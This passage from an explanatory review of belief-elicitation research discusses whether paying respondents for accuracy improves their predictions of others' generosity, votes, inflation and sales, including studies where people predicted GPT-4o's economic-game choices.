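| The same, but the stranger receives double | 20.7 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 0.47 |
| Share cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 55.3 | 56.3 | 22.1 | 0.22 |

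The average prediction is much closer to the truth than individual predictions typically are. For tokens given to a stranger, the typical error of an individual prediction (the square root of the average squared error) is about 21 tokens, as large as the average gift.

The last column measures the consensus effect. People who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can help the other by giving up some of their own payoff, expected about 22 percentage points more cooperation than people who didn't. That is less than the 33 points that would be reasonable for someone who starts out knowing nothing about how common cooperation is, so it may not be an error.

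The gifts are harder to excuse. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than another person predicted that others would give 5.5 tokens more. In a standard model with bell-shaped beliefs, the right weight on one's own choice is

weight = uncertainty² / (uncertainty² + spread²)

where *uncertainty* is the standard deviation of the respondent's beliefs about the average gift and *spread* is the standard deviation of individual gifts, here 22.5 tokens. A weight of 0.55 requires an uncertainty of about 25 tokens. A person who thought every average from 0 to 100 equally likely would have an uncertainty of 29, so respondents would have to know almost nothing about how much people give. Most adults probably know more than that, which suggests that they did lean too heavily on themselves. Some of the link could also run the other way, if people gave more because they expected others to.

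Generous people overestimate how generous others are and selfish people underestimate it, so their errors mostly cancel out when the respondents resemble the reference group. But if the respondents are more generous overall than the people they are predicting, the average prediction will be too high. A researcher who asks charity volunteers to predict the general public's behaviour should therefore expect this bias, however many volunteers she recruits.

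### Expecting others to be selfish

In some experiments, even people's average prediction of others' generosity is badly wrong. In *Beliefs about people's prosociality*, Molnár and Heintz ran sessions with 117 participants, mostly students, in 2014. One person chose between two ways to split money with a partner, for example 700 units for herself and 200 for the partner, or 600 each. On average, participants expected 64 percent of people to take the 700, but only 22 percent did.

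A tendency to guess closer to 50 percent can't explain that gap, because it shouldn't raise a prediction from 22 percent to 64. It could explain some of the other results. When the unequal option also paid the chooser less, only 7 percent took it, and participants predicted a higher percentage. When the same sums were at stake either way and the only choice was who got the larger share, 90 percent favoured themselves, and this was the only case in which participants didn't overestimate selfishness.

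Molnár and Heintz measured beliefs in two ways. Before learning the other person's choice, each partner repeatedly chose between accepting whatever that person had chosen and taking a sure amount. Someone who switches to the sure amount at 360, when the possible transfers are 200 and 600, appears to see a (360 − 200) / (600 − 200) = 40 percent chance of the generous choice. The researchers adjusted these figures for each person's dislike of risk, and paid out on 4 of the 80 decisions. Afterwards, they asked participants how many of 100 people had chosen each option, without rewarding accuracy, to avoid hedging.

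The unpaid estimates were more pessimistic than the beliefs inferred from the paid decisions. Payment may not explain this difference, because the two measures also differed in other ways. Each decision concerned one partner, while the unpaid question concerned 100 people, and Molnár and Heintz cite evidence that people are more optimistic about an individual than about the population that the individual comes from. Any dislike of being let down by a partner would have the opposite effect, making the inferred beliefs look more pessimistic than the unpaid estimates.

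One explanation for the pessimism, which Molnár and Heintz take from Fetchenhauer and Dunning, is that people discover their mistake when they trust someone selfish, but not when they avoid someone who would have treated them well. Another possibility is that most people think they are more generous than average, and so underestimate how generous others are.

Predictions aren't always pessimistic, though. Respondents in the study by He and colleagues slightly overestimated how much people would give, and were almost exactly right about cooperation. These respondents were paid for their predictions, but they also came from a different population and predicted different choices. In the Budapest researchers' example, being fair cost the chooser only 100 units and gained the partner 400, so most people were generous. Respondents may not have appreciated how much the low cost mattered.

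### The size and direction of misperceptions

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, gathered 434 beliefs, covering over a million observations, from 81 papers reporting field studies and surveys on subjects such as politics, income, immigration and health. They counted a respondent's belief as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. By that measure, only a fifth of the beliefs had a majority of respondents correct, and over 30 percent had more than three-quarters of respondents wrong.

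People tend to err in the same direction. For about 80 percent of the beliefs, the number of people on one side of the truth was at least 1.5 times the number on the other, and for almost half it was more than 2.5 times. In Europe, three people overestimate the share of immigrants for every one who underestimates it, and in the United States the ratio is more than 11 to 1. Random carelessness alone would not usually produce errors this lopsided.

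A pull towards 50 percent doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors either. If it were, people should do best on questions where the true answer is near the middle of the scale, but Bursztyn and Yang found no such pattern. This doesn't contradict Huck and Weizsacker, whose participants judged unfamiliar lottery choices. People asked about immigrants can draw on news reports and political opinions, which can push their answers well past the middle.

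Respondents were generally more accurate about their own group than about others, although the studies that allow this comparison mostly concern American political parties. The direction of the consensus effect also depends on the group. People tend to think that members of their own group share their views and behaviour, but that members of other groups are their opposites. A researcher therefore can't remove the effect with one standard correction, and needs to know whether respondents see the reference group as their own.

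Bursztyn and Yang also checked whether the studies that paid for accuracy found fewer mistaken beliefs, and found no systematic relationship. This is useful evidence that widespread misperceptions are not just a product of unpaid surveys. It is weak evidence about what payment does, because the paid and unpaid studies asked different people different questions. If researchers tended to pay for answers to harder questions, that could hide a real benefit of payment.

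The half-standard-deviation measure could also miss a benefit of payment. If the standard deviation is that of the answers, the range counted as correct narrows as the answers become more consistent. In the earlier example, payment cut the mean absolute error from 22 to 14 but left the average answer at 54 when the truth was 40. Two of the five unpaid answers would count as correct, but none of the paid ones would. Even if the answers formed a bell curve centred exactly on the truth, only 38 percent would count as correct.

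Two other things may distort the totals. Journals may prefer studies that find misperceptions, as Bursztyn and Yang acknowledge. And when an opinion carries a stigma, respondents' guesses about what others think may be more accurate than what those others say about themselves in a survey.

### Confidence about people who disagree

Errors about other groups do more damage if people don't know they are making them. In a set of online experiments, American participants read how a past survey respondent had answered one question, such as whether people get what they deserve, and predicted that person's answer to another on a five-point scale. They then rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and could ask to see up to five more of the person's answers before predicting again. The researchers counted the respondent as an out-group member if the participant had clearly disagreed with the respondent's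 answer to the first question. Participants were about 75 percent confident in their predictions about out-group members, but more than 60 percent of those predictions were wrong.

The participants received payment for taking part but no reward for accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy is also less clear than it looks from the two percentages. A prediction counted as right only if it matched the answer exactly, so "slightly agree" was wrong when the answer was "strongly agree", and a random guess would have been right only 20 percent of the time. The top of the confidence scale meant "extremely confident", which isn't a probability, so a participant who chose 75 might have meant that she was fairly sure of being close. A better test would ask participants for the chance that their prediction is exactly right and pay them for that answer under a scoring rule.

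### AI systems as the reference group

A few researchers have asked people to predict an AI system instead of a human group. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school maths problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. In December 2023, 911 people estimated the chance that it had solved particular problems, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Each estimate could earn 10 cents under a binarized rule. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 percent, close to the 82 percent of problems it solved, because people's overestimates on easy problems offset their underestimates on hard ones. They assumed that what is hard for people is hard for ChatGPT, and expected it to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest, when it did about equally well on both.

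In January 2025, He and colleagues had 300 people predict the choices GPT-4o made on behalf of a human user, with the same 10-cent prize as in their later experiment on predicting people. GPT-4o gave away 49 of 100 tokens on average and cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 10 percent of the time. Respondents predicted 32 tokens and 51 percent, much closer to their own averages of 27 and 57. In all nine decisions that respondents had also made themselves, their average prediction was closer to their own behaviour than to GPT-4o's. People who used AI more often were no more accurate. The consensus effect was about as strong as in predictions about people, but it no longer cancelled out because the respondents and the model behaved so differently. GPT-4o is now old, so these figures can't show how well people would predict current models. People may well continue to base their predictions on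 their own choices, since that habit doesn't depend on what the model does.

### Predicting what pay does to accuracy

Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, asked respondents to predict how much better people do when they are paid more for accuracy, which a researcher also has to guess when setting a prize. First, 600 people looked at grids of 225 coloured balls and judged which of two colours was more common. Half earned $1.25 for each correct answer and half earned 5 cents. The higher-paid group was right 69 percent of the time and the lower-paid group 63 percent.

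Another 393 people then estimated how accurate each group had been, and earned 50 cents for an estimate within 2 percentage points of the true figure. Only 55.2 percent thought the better-paid group had been more accurate, while 19.3 percent expected no difference and 25.4 percent thought it had been less accurate. On average, however, they expected a gap of just under 6 points, almost exactly the true one. Their average estimates for the two groups, 56 and 62 percent, were both too low. This looks like the common tendency to estimate too close to 50 percent, which is the accuracy expected from guessing.

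Some of the reversed answers are probably noise. Respondents did ten rounds of another task between the two estimates, and heard about the second pay level only just before the second estimate. The differences between their two estimates had a standard deviation of 16.5 points. In a bell curve with that spread and an average of 6 points, more than a third of the differences would be negative, even if nobody believed that higher pay makes people less accurate.

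Noise doesn't seem to explain everything, though. Dasaratha and He also showed respondents pairs of conflicting answers, one from each pay group, and asked how likely each colour was to be correct. Only about 42 percent of these judgements favoured the better-paid person's answer, even though respondents now knew both pay levels. Respondents who were better at the ball task were more likely to understand the effect of pay, but those who spent longer on the questions were not. If respondents lacked ability more than effort, a bigger prize for the estimates might not have helped much.

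## Does payment improve accuracy when respondents have no reason to shade their answers?

Respondents with no reason to shade their answers can still predict badly. A prize can make a careless respondent think, but it doesn't give her new information about the group. Experiments comparing paid with unpaid predictions have produced different estimates of how much payment helps. Much of the difference seems to depend on what evidence the respondents had, and whether they would have used it without a prize.

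### Ten rounds of a public goods game

*The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments* (Gächter and Renner, 2010) provides the clearest result in favour of payment. Its participants played a public goods game in groups of four, in which each player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a shared project. If each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, contributing one token creates 1.6 tokens for the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens poorer. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, although everyone would be better off if everyone contributed than if nobody did.

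In each of ten rounds, players estimated the average contribution of the other three members of their group. Some players earned nothing for accuracy. Others earned a fixed reward if their estimate was close enough to the truth, and otherwise a reward that shrank as the error grew. Charness and colleagues note that this rule isn't strictly incentive compatible, but they count it among the simple rules.

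| | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates exactly right | 13% | 17% |
| Average error, counting direction (tokens) | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation of the errors (tokens) | 4.75 | 3.68 |

The average squared error fell from 23.4 to 13.6, and the typical error (its square root) from 4.8 tokens to 3.7. More than 90% of the improvement in squared error came from reduced scatter, and the rest from reduced bias. Four more answers per hundred were exactly right, so a researcher who looked only at exact hits might have concluded that payment hardly mattered.

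In the first round, before anyone had seen the others contribute, paid and unpaid players' estimates were about equally inaccurate. In later rounds, the paid players' errors fell faster. The prize therefore seems to have made players watch more closely what the others had just done. If it had worked by making them imagine more carefully what strangers would do, it should have helped from the start.

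Suppose, for example, that the others always contribute 8 tokens on average and every player starts by guessing 14. Paid players correct half of their remaining error after each round, so their errors are 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, while unpaid players correct only a quarter, so their errors are 6, 4.5, 3.4 and so on. Both groups give the same first answer, but over ten rounds the average error is 1.2 tokens for paid players and 2.3 for unpaid players. A researcher who asks a single question and gives no feedback, as in the charity example, gets only the first answer.

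Learning isn't the only possible explanation, because payment also changed the behaviour that players were predicting. Groups whose members earned money for their predictions tended to contribute more than groups that made unpaid predictions or no predictions. If their contributions were also steadier from round to round, they would have been easier to predict even for players who were no more attentive.

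Other public goods experiments have had mixed results on this side effect. Charness and colleagues report that Croson found lower contributions when she paid for predictions, while Wilcox and Feltovich found no difference. Paying for predictions might raise or lower contributions, but a researcher can't count on either. To measure the effect of payment on accuracy alone, she needs respondents who can't affect the behaviour they are predicting.

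### Watching other people play

People who watch a recorded game have no reason to shade their predictions about the players. In *Incentive effects* (Wang, 2011), observers saw five rounds of a matching game between two players from an earlier study, then stated how likely one player was to choose a given action in each of the next five rounds. The game was like the one Palfrey and Wang used. Observers paid under the quadratic rule gave more accurate forecasts than unpaid observers. Paid observers were also more accurate when Wang looked at the beliefs of groups, and when observers revised their forecasts after seeing each other's.

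The result for groups is informative because averaging answers reduces independent noise. If unpaid observers had only typed more carelessly, averaging their answers should have closed much of the gap with paid observers, though small groups would still have left some noise.

The advantage was small, however. Paid observers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.077 with players' actual choices, and so accounted for about 0.6 percent of the variation in those choices. The correlation for unpaid observers was not distinguishable from zero.

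A positive correlation doesn't guarantee a good Brier score either. Suppose players choose both actions equally often and the forecasts have no overall bias. With a correlation of 0.077, the forecasts beat a constant answer of 50 percent only if their standard deviation is below about 8 points. If it is 20 points, the Brier score is about 0.275, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. Paid observers gave more extreme probabilities than unpaid ones, so they may have known slightly more and still scored worse because they overstated it.

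Wang treats the bolder answers as a sign that paid forecasts were less random. Charness and colleagues object that people who answered near 50 may have been honestly reporting their uncertainty. Their objection is persuasive for this game, because a player who wants to win has good reason to be unpredictable.

### A single bargaining game

*Belief Elicitation: A Horse Race among Truth Serums* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared unpaid answers with five paid methods. Participants played an ultimatum game with six ways to divide the money. Before learning the outcome, each proposer stated the chance that the responder would accept each division, and each responder stated the chance that the proposer had offered that division. The paid methods included the quadratic rule, a list of choices between a bet and a guaranteed payment, and versions that corrected for participants' attitudes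 to risk.

Unpaid answers predicted the other players' behaviour about as well as any of the paid ones and were at least as consistent. Charness and colleagues report that the chances unpaid respondents gave for an event and its opposite came closer to adding up to 100 percent than those paid respondents gave.

Payment did improve one thing, the fit between proposers' beliefs and their own offers. Even so, the paid beliefs correctly predicted only about 30 percent of the offers, compared with the 17 percent expected from picking one of the six possible offers at random. The test also depends on assumptions about what proposers want.

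Payment can bring a report closer to what someone believes without bringing it closer to the truth, which helps explain why specialists read the same experiments differently. Danz and colleagues cite the studies by Gächter and Renner, Wang, and Trautmann and van de Kuilen as evidence for paying for beliefs. Charness and colleagues cite the Trautmann and van de Kuilen study as evidence that complicated payment schemes gain little. Researchers have some reason to pay for proposers' beliefs if they want to explain the proposers' offers, but almost none if they want accurate forecasts of what responders will do.

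### Surveys about facts, prices and sales

Several larger studies have tested payment in surveys, but the questions were about facts, prices or the respondent's own business. These studies can show whether a prize makes people try harder or search for an answer, but they are weaker evidence about whether it helps people judge how others behave.

In the German survey by Grewenig and colleagues, the reward made answers about school spending more accurate, probably because it led people to search online. Without the reward, 50 people gave an answer that exactly matched one of the top search results, compared with 277 with it, an increase of about 12 percentage points.

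Searching may not explain the whole improvement. All of those numbers fell within the rewarded range, but so did 37 percent of the answers from people who weren't offered a reward. If the extra searchers resembled everyone else, the same share of them would have answered within that range without searching. The matching answers would then account for only about 7 of the 13 percentage points that the reward added to the share of answers in range. People who searched but entered some other number could account for more of the increase.

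Carelessness may explain part of the rest. Without the reward, 16 percent of respondents put yearly spending per student below 100 euros, an answer few people could believe after a moment's thought. The reward reduced that share by 6 percentage points. In a later sample, merely encouraging people to search raised the share who said they had searched from 1 to 15 percent, and the share of answers in range by 9 percentage points. It did not reduce the share of answers below 100 euros, although these were already rarer in that sample.

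The reward also had an effect after it was removed. When Grewenig and colleagues repeated the spending question about two weeks later with no reward for anyone, people from the rewarded group were still 11 points more likely to give an answer in range. They took no longer to answer than the others, so they had probably remembered what they found. Researchers who survey the same people twice can therefore expect a reward in the first survey to change respondents' beliefs in the second.

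Extra time did not make answers to the earnings question more accurate, which shows that effort can achieve little without information. About 82 percent of unpaid respondents underestimated what people without a professional qualification earn. However, respondents had less room to improve on this question because they were all told what people with an apprenticeship earn, and that figure probably kept many guesses reasonable.

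### Inflation forecasts

Payment had a much larger effect in the inflation survey by Drobot and colleagues. They recruited 1,000 Americans online in September 2024 and asked them to forecast inflation over the next year. Half could earn $10 for a perfect forecast, with the prize halved for each percentage point of error. The other half received a flat fee, set to match what the researchers expected the first half to earn.

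| | No accuracy pay for this forecast | Accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of inflation | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Standard deviation of forecasts (points) | 23.8 | 17.0 |
| Forecasts rounded to a whole number | 91% | 77% |

Professional forecasters expected 2.1 percent at the time, so the paid average was much closer to their forecast. Drobot and colleagues used professional forecasts as the benchmark because the outcome was still a year away. The paid average also looks sensible next to the latest official inflation rate of 2.5 percent, though being closer to the experts doesn't prove it was right.

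Individual forecasts were still poor with the prize. Their typical distance from the professionals' forecast of 2.1 percent fell from about 24 points to 17. The paid average looks accurate because forecasts of very high inflation and of falling prices offset each other. The prize made both kinds of extreme forecast less common, which is consistent with many people typing numbers without much thought when there was no prize.

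Online searching probably can't explain the fall in the average. In a second wave of the survey, 15 percent of paid respondents and 8 percent of unpaid ones said they had consulted a source. If the extra 7 percent had caused the whole 3.4-point drop, each of them would have had to lower their forecast by nearly 50 points. Searching could account for the drop only if the searchers would otherwise have given some of the most extreme answers, or if many more people searched than admitted it.

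The payment rule may explain part of the fall in the average forecast. Suppose a respondent sees a 40 percent chance that inflation will be 2 percent, a 30 percent chance of 5 percent, and a 30 percent chance of 8 percent. Her mean forecast is 4.7 percent, and she might well report it if she were unpaid. Under the halving rule, that answer would earn $3.36 on average, while an answer of 2 percent would earn $4.42. The prize therefore gives her a reason to lower her answer by 2.7 percentage points even though her beliefs haven't changed. The rule can't explain why implausible answers became rarer, but it makes the change in the average harder to interpret.

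The same problem affects a second result. After reading the US central bank's inflation forecast, respondents divided 100 percent among ten inflation ranges, and some could earn $10 multiplied by the probability they had put on the correct range. Paid respondents put more weight on the range containing the central bank's forecast. Drobot and colleagues conclude that payment made people learn more from the information. But this linear rule rewards exaggeration, so respondents who understood it would concentrate their answers on the range they thought most likely, even if they had learned nothing extra.

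Two other findings are less certain than they look. In the flat-fee group, which had no accuracy pay, women's forecasts were about 7 points higher than men's. In the group with accuracy pay for this forecast alone, the gap was 2.8 points and not statistically significant, so Drobot and colleagues say that payment closes the gender gap. However, the difference between the two gaps is about as large as its standard error, so it could be chance. The link between forecasts and spending plans was statistically significant only with accuracy pay, but the estimates with and without it were close enough that the difference could also be chance.

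The evidence that people took more care is stronger. Paid respondents spent about one to two minutes longer on the survey. In the second wave, respondents gave both a single forecast and a set of probabilities. The forecast differed from the mean of the probabilities by an average of 3.6 points with accuracy pay and 9.8 points without it.

### Firms forecasting their own sales

A prize of a few dollars might be too small to improve accuracy. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, tested much larger ones on American businesses. They collected 18,060 responses from 6,594 firms over five years, mostly from founders or chief executives. In several rounds, they randomly varied the reward, from nothing to $400, for predicting the next quarter's sales to within 10 percent. They could check the answers against records from the company that processed the firms' payments.

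Eighteen percent of forecasts were close enough to count as accurate, and the average forecast was 16 percent too optimistic. The $400 prize reduced this average over-optimism by about three quarters, but each additional $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points.

The two results are compatible because shared optimism made up little of the error. According to an earlier version of the study, *Rationalizing entrepreneurs’ forecasts*, bias accounted for only 7.3 percent of the average squared error. Removing three quarters of the bias would then reduce the average squared error by about 7 percent and the typical error by less than 4 percent. In Gächter and Renner's study, by contrast, payment reduced scatter far more than bias. One possible reason is that owners have motives for optimism that players predicting strangers lack, such as reassuring their staff or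 themselves.

Prizes on this scale are an expensive way to improve accuracy. Offering $400 instead of no reward would add about 3.6 accurate forecasts for every 100 firms. If about 20 of the 100 firms won, the prizes would cost $8,000, or more than $2,000 for each additional accurate forecast. A researcher who only needs the average forecast gets better value, because the prize removed most of the firms' shared optimism.

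Showing owners a summary of their recent sales raised the share of accurate forecasts by about 2 percentage points, roughly as much as adding $220 to the prize. Owners could see these figures in their accounts at any time, but many apparently didn't check them unprompted, even though Bloom and colleagues estimate that checking was worth about $500 an hour in survey rewards alone. Training in forecasting had no measurable effect. Neither the prize nor the sales summary improved forecasts in later rounds, whereas the German respondents remembered the spending figure. The prize may have made owners temporarily more cautious without teaching them anything they could use again.

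Bloom and colleagues also asked economists to predict these results. The economists expected the interventions to improve accuracy at least twice as much as they actually did.

### How the reviewers disagree

Charness and colleagues looked for experiments in which a complex payment rule clearly outperformed unpaid questions and found only two with credible statistics: Wang's, and one by Massoni and colleagues in which participants judged which of two circles contained more dots and stated how confident they were. The reviewers conclude that complex rules don't systematically outperform unpaid questions, which are also cheaper, quicker and easier to understand. They would therefore choose unpaid questions over complex rules in most ordinary experiments.

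They make an exception for simple prizes, which they expect to reduce scatter and probably improve accuracy. They base this on Gächter and Renner's experiment and say that researchers have hardly tested it elsewhere. The surveys described above help fill this gap, because they all used prizes that take a sentence or two to explain. Grewenig and colleagues chose a simple prize because over a third of their respondents had only a basic school education. The results were mixed, but nobody found that a simple prize made answers less accurate. Drobot and colleagues also report, from a companion study, that simple rewards produced more consistent inflation forecasts than incentive-compatible ones did.

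*Belief Elicitation: A User's Guide* (Healy and Leo, 2025) recommends how best to use methods that reward truthful answers. The evidence listed in Healy's course slides is more favourable to payment than the verdict of Charness and colleagues. The slides include older studies to which Charness and colleagues give less weight, such as Wright and Aboul-Ezz (1988), in which paid estimates of quantities like average scores on a business school entrance test were more accurate. The slides also include studies in which payment made no difference or did harm.

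Healy cites Trautmann and van de Kuilen's experiment both as evidence that payment reduces noise and as evidence that it doesn't improve accuracy. The reviewers also disagree about the result of the dots experiment. Charness and colleagues say probability matching did better than unpaid answers, while Healy says the two did equally well.

Some of the disagreement comes from the payment rule. In the dots experiment, the quadratic rule did worse than no payment on almost every measure, while probability matching did well on the same measures. Participants under the quadratic rule gave too many answers of 50 and 100 percent. A researcher who had tested only that rule would have concluded that payment makes people worse at judging their own confidence.

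The comparison group matters too, because respondents may try hard out of goodwill. Friedman, Oh and Webb (2025) tested a bonus meant to make people want to return a favour to the researcher. In an online experiment with 2,428 people, the bonus modestly improved the correctness and consistency of their answers. If a generous flat fee has a similar effect, paying for accuracy will appear to help less when compared with that fee than when compared with no payment.

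### Whether respondents had evidence to use

The size of the benefit also seems to depend on whether respondents had something to learn from.

| What respondents predicted | Evidence available to them | Effect of accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in the first round | None from the game | None |
| Contributions in later rounds | Earlier rounds | Smaller errors |
| Moves in a recorded game | Five rounds of play | Slightly more informative forecasts |
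| Offers and responses in one ultimatum game | None from the game | No clear change in accuracy |
| Average earnings in Germany | Little that was easy to find | None |
| School spending in Germany | Search results | More answers near the truth |
| Inflation in the United States | News and memory | Fewer extreme forecasts |
| The firm's own sales | Its own records | Less optimism, few extra accurate forecasts |

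In four rows, counting inflation, respondents had little or no evidence beyond general knowledge. Payment did not improve accuracy in three of those four, but it usually helped at least a little in the other rows. A laboratory experiment by Burfurd and Wilkening found a similar pattern. Charness and colleagues report that probability matching improved answers when participants had to combine evidence from several draws, but only among those who were good at such reasoning. When the draws gave no new information, unpaid answers were better.

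An experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman is an exception. Participants guessed how much of a hidden wheel was blue and could spin it up to 20 times before guessing. Payment under the quadratic rule changed neither the average guess nor, after the early rounds, the number of spins. Unpaid participants were already collecting the evidence, so they didn't need a prize to motivate them. The business owners are an exception for the opposite reason, since many of them ignored useful records even with hundreds of dollars at stake.

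This pattern comes from comparing experiments that also differ in their participants, prizes and measures of accuracy. A reviewer of the article by Charness and colleagues warned that a dishonest researcher could make either method look better by slightly changing the task. A researcher could test the pattern directly in the charity example by offering the $5 prize to a random half of respondents, then letting a random half of each group open a page showing what ten of the 100 people did. If payment works mainly by making people use evidence, the prize should improve predictions much more among respondents who have that page.

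## Does payment improve accuracy when self-image or party loyalty is at stake?

A person who has just refused to give to charity has a reason to say that hardly anyone gives, and a loyal Democrat or Republican has a reason to say that the other side is ignorant or violent. When a prize for accuracy makes such answers costly, some respondents stop giving them. Others keep giving them, and it is harder to work out why.

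### What people who kept their money say about others

*Experimental evidence on the role of beliefs in prosocial behaviour* (Xue, 2023) reports an online experiment, run with Lata Gangadharan and Philip Grossman, that closely resembles the charity example. American participants received $2.50 and could give 40 cents of it to a charity they had chosen. The gift had a 10 percent chance of going through, so agreeing to give cost 4 cents on average. The researchers doubled any gift that went through. Overall, 57 percent agreed to give.

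Participants then estimated how many of ten earlier participants had agreed to give. One group got no reward for accuracy. A second could win 40 cents for guessing the exact number. A third used the list version of probability matching, choosing in each of 11 rows between receiving whatever one earlier participant had given (40 cents or nothing) and a lottery for 40 cents.

| Method | People | Average estimate by non-donors (out of 10) | Average estimate by donors (out of 10) |
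|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy pay | 100 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Exact-match prize | 102 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| List of choices | 115 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The right answer was about 5.7. Without payment for accuracy, people who had kept their money underestimated the share of donors by 28 percentage points, while donors were almost exactly right. The exact-match prize reduced the non-donors' error to 21 points, which could be due to chance. The list reduced it to 5 points.

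The evidence against the simple prize is weaker than it looks because about 64 percent of the people in that group gave, leaving only about 37 non-donors. The prize raised non-donors' estimates by 0.63 of a person, with a standard error of 0.52, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with the prize removing more than half of the bias.

Larger prizes don't reliably help either. Xue cites an experiment by Di Tella and colleagues in which people who could take more money from a partner were more likely to believe the partner was selfish, even when they could earn a large reward for a correct belief. In an experiment by Coutts, higher payments sometimes increased the bias in people's stated beliefs about outcomes they hoped for.

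### Money or the form of the question

The list had a much larger effect than the exact-match prize even though it penalised false answers much less, so higher stakes do not explain its effect. Xue gives the example of a participant who says that 2 of the 10 gave when half of all participants do. Under the exact-match prize, her chance of winning is 4 percent, compared with 25 percent if she had said 5, so the false answer costs her about 8 cents on average. Under the list, her chance falls only from 64 to 61 percent, which costs her about 1 cent.

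Xue's explanation is that the list draws attention to money and away from self-image. In each row, participants choose between two payments, and they are never asked directly how generous other people are. She credits this way of asking about beliefs to Andreoni and Sanchez (2019), who study how people can protect a reputation for generosity by portraying others as selfish.

To separate the effects of the framing and the payment method, Xue gave another 128 people a list plainly described as a measure of how likely they thought others were to donate. Non-donors' estimates were still well above the unpaid ones and did not differ significantly from those made with the original list. Xue concludes that both the framing and the method matter, but the result is stronger evidence for the method's effect, because stating the list's purpose did not clearly bring the bias back.

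But the list may also have pulled people towards its middle. Someone who switches to the lottery halfway down appears to expect about 5 givers, which happens to be close to the truth. If everyone put a weight of 0.7 on the middle of the list and 0.3 on what they would have said without pay, the unpaid averages of 2.9 and 5.9 would become 4.4 and 5.3. That would fully explain the donors' average and nearly two-thirds of the change among non-donors. (A regression in the same study puts the donors' average under the list nearer 5.8, which would leave less room for this explanation.)

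Xue doubts that people simply moved towards the middle, because their estimates had no clear relation to their scores on a reasoning test. She also asked another 51 participants how they had decided where to switch, and more than 90 percent said they had considered how likely an earlier participant was to give. But people can consider this and still move towards the middle. A better test would use a choice that 10 or 90 percent of people make. Estimates should then move towards the true figure if the list removes bias, or towards 50 percent if it only pulls people to the middle.

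Some of the difference between 3.6 and 5.2 may also come from the payment methods rather than self-image, because the exact-match prize rewards people for reporting the value they think most likely, while the list rewards them for reporting something closer to the mean of their beliefs.

Xue also dropped 33 of the original 148 people in the list group because they switched back and forth or in the wrong direction. Those who remained had slightly higher reasoning scores than the unpaid group. She estimated the dropped participants' beliefs by counting how often they chose the earlier participant's gift, and the results were similar to everyone else's.

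### Excuses or ordinary beliefs

If non-donors were excusing the choice they had just made, the bias should disappear when they predict first. Xue had 99 people predict for the exact-match prize before they knew they would be able to donate. Those who later refused estimated 3.7 givers on average, and those who later gave estimated 6.0, much as before.

Other participants made predictions without ever facing the choice. If refusing prompts people to make excuses, those who did face it should have given lower estimates on average. Their estimates were instead about 0.2 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Xue suggests that some people have come to believe, over years of turning down appeals, that others refuse too. Beliefs could also affect giving, because someone who thinks that few people give may see less reason to do so herself.

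The consensus effect could also explain the unpaid participants' predictions. If everyone started out slightly pessimistic, expecting 44 percent to give, and then moved 15 points towards their own choice, non-donors would say 29 percent and donors 59 percent, almost exactly what the unpaid participants said. Xue rejects this explanation because the effect should have made donors overestimate giving, and they didn't, but in this account their initial pessimism cancels out the overestimate. Nobody is protecting a self-image, and non-donors answer honestly, so a prize could not improve their accuracy by discouraging dishonest answers.

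Xue's experiment is therefore good evidence that the form of a paid question can change what non-donors report, but weaker evidence that they were misreporting their beliefs. She also warns that the more accurate answers may not reflect the beliefs people act on.

### Party loyalty and questions of fact

Most research on payment and party loyalty concerns factual questions. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which Americans answered questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as whether the budget deficit rose while Bill Clinton was president. Among participants randomly chosen to earn money for correct answers, the gap between the two parties' answers was about 55 percent smaller in one experiment and 60 percent smaller in the other. In the second experiment, another group could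 also earn money by admitting that they didn't know, and their gap was about 80 percent smaller than the unpaid group's.

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) found a similar effect in two nationally representative surveys about the economy. In 2004, 618 people answered questions on subjects such as unemployment and the federal debt, and some earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, the researchers divided 1,511 people into three groups. One earned $2 for each correct answer, one read an appeal to be accurate, and one got neither. Both the money and the appeal significantly reduced the differences between the parties' answers.

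Respondents had only about a minute for each question, so they probably didn't look up the answers, whereas many in the German survey seem to have done so. The success of the appeal is more surprising, since it offered no money. It said only that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy would help the research. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as requests for their opinion. Some respondents may therefore have given answers that favoured their party because they misunderstood what the researcher wanted, which a sentence of instructions could easily correct. In the German survey, where respondents had no obvious side to defend, a similar appeal made no difference.

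These results apply to predictions about other people only by analogy. A respondent may remember reading that unemployment fell, but she has probably never seen a figure for how many Republicans would support a violent protester. If she doesn't know the truth, she can't admit it to win a prize. The loyal answer is also less obvious when the question is about a group. A Democrat who wants to support her side could say that few people voted for Donald Trump, to make him look unpopular, or that many did, to show how serious the danger is.

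### Predicting how other people voted

Carlson and Hill (2021), in *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, tested whether payment makes predictions about real voters more accurate. Each participant made predictions about four respondents to the American National Election Study, a long-running survey. For each respondent, the participant estimated the chance that the respondent had voted for Trump or for Hillary Clinton in 2016, then revised the estimate four times after learning facts such as the respondent's race, state or party. The researchers randomly chose which participants could earn money for accuracy.

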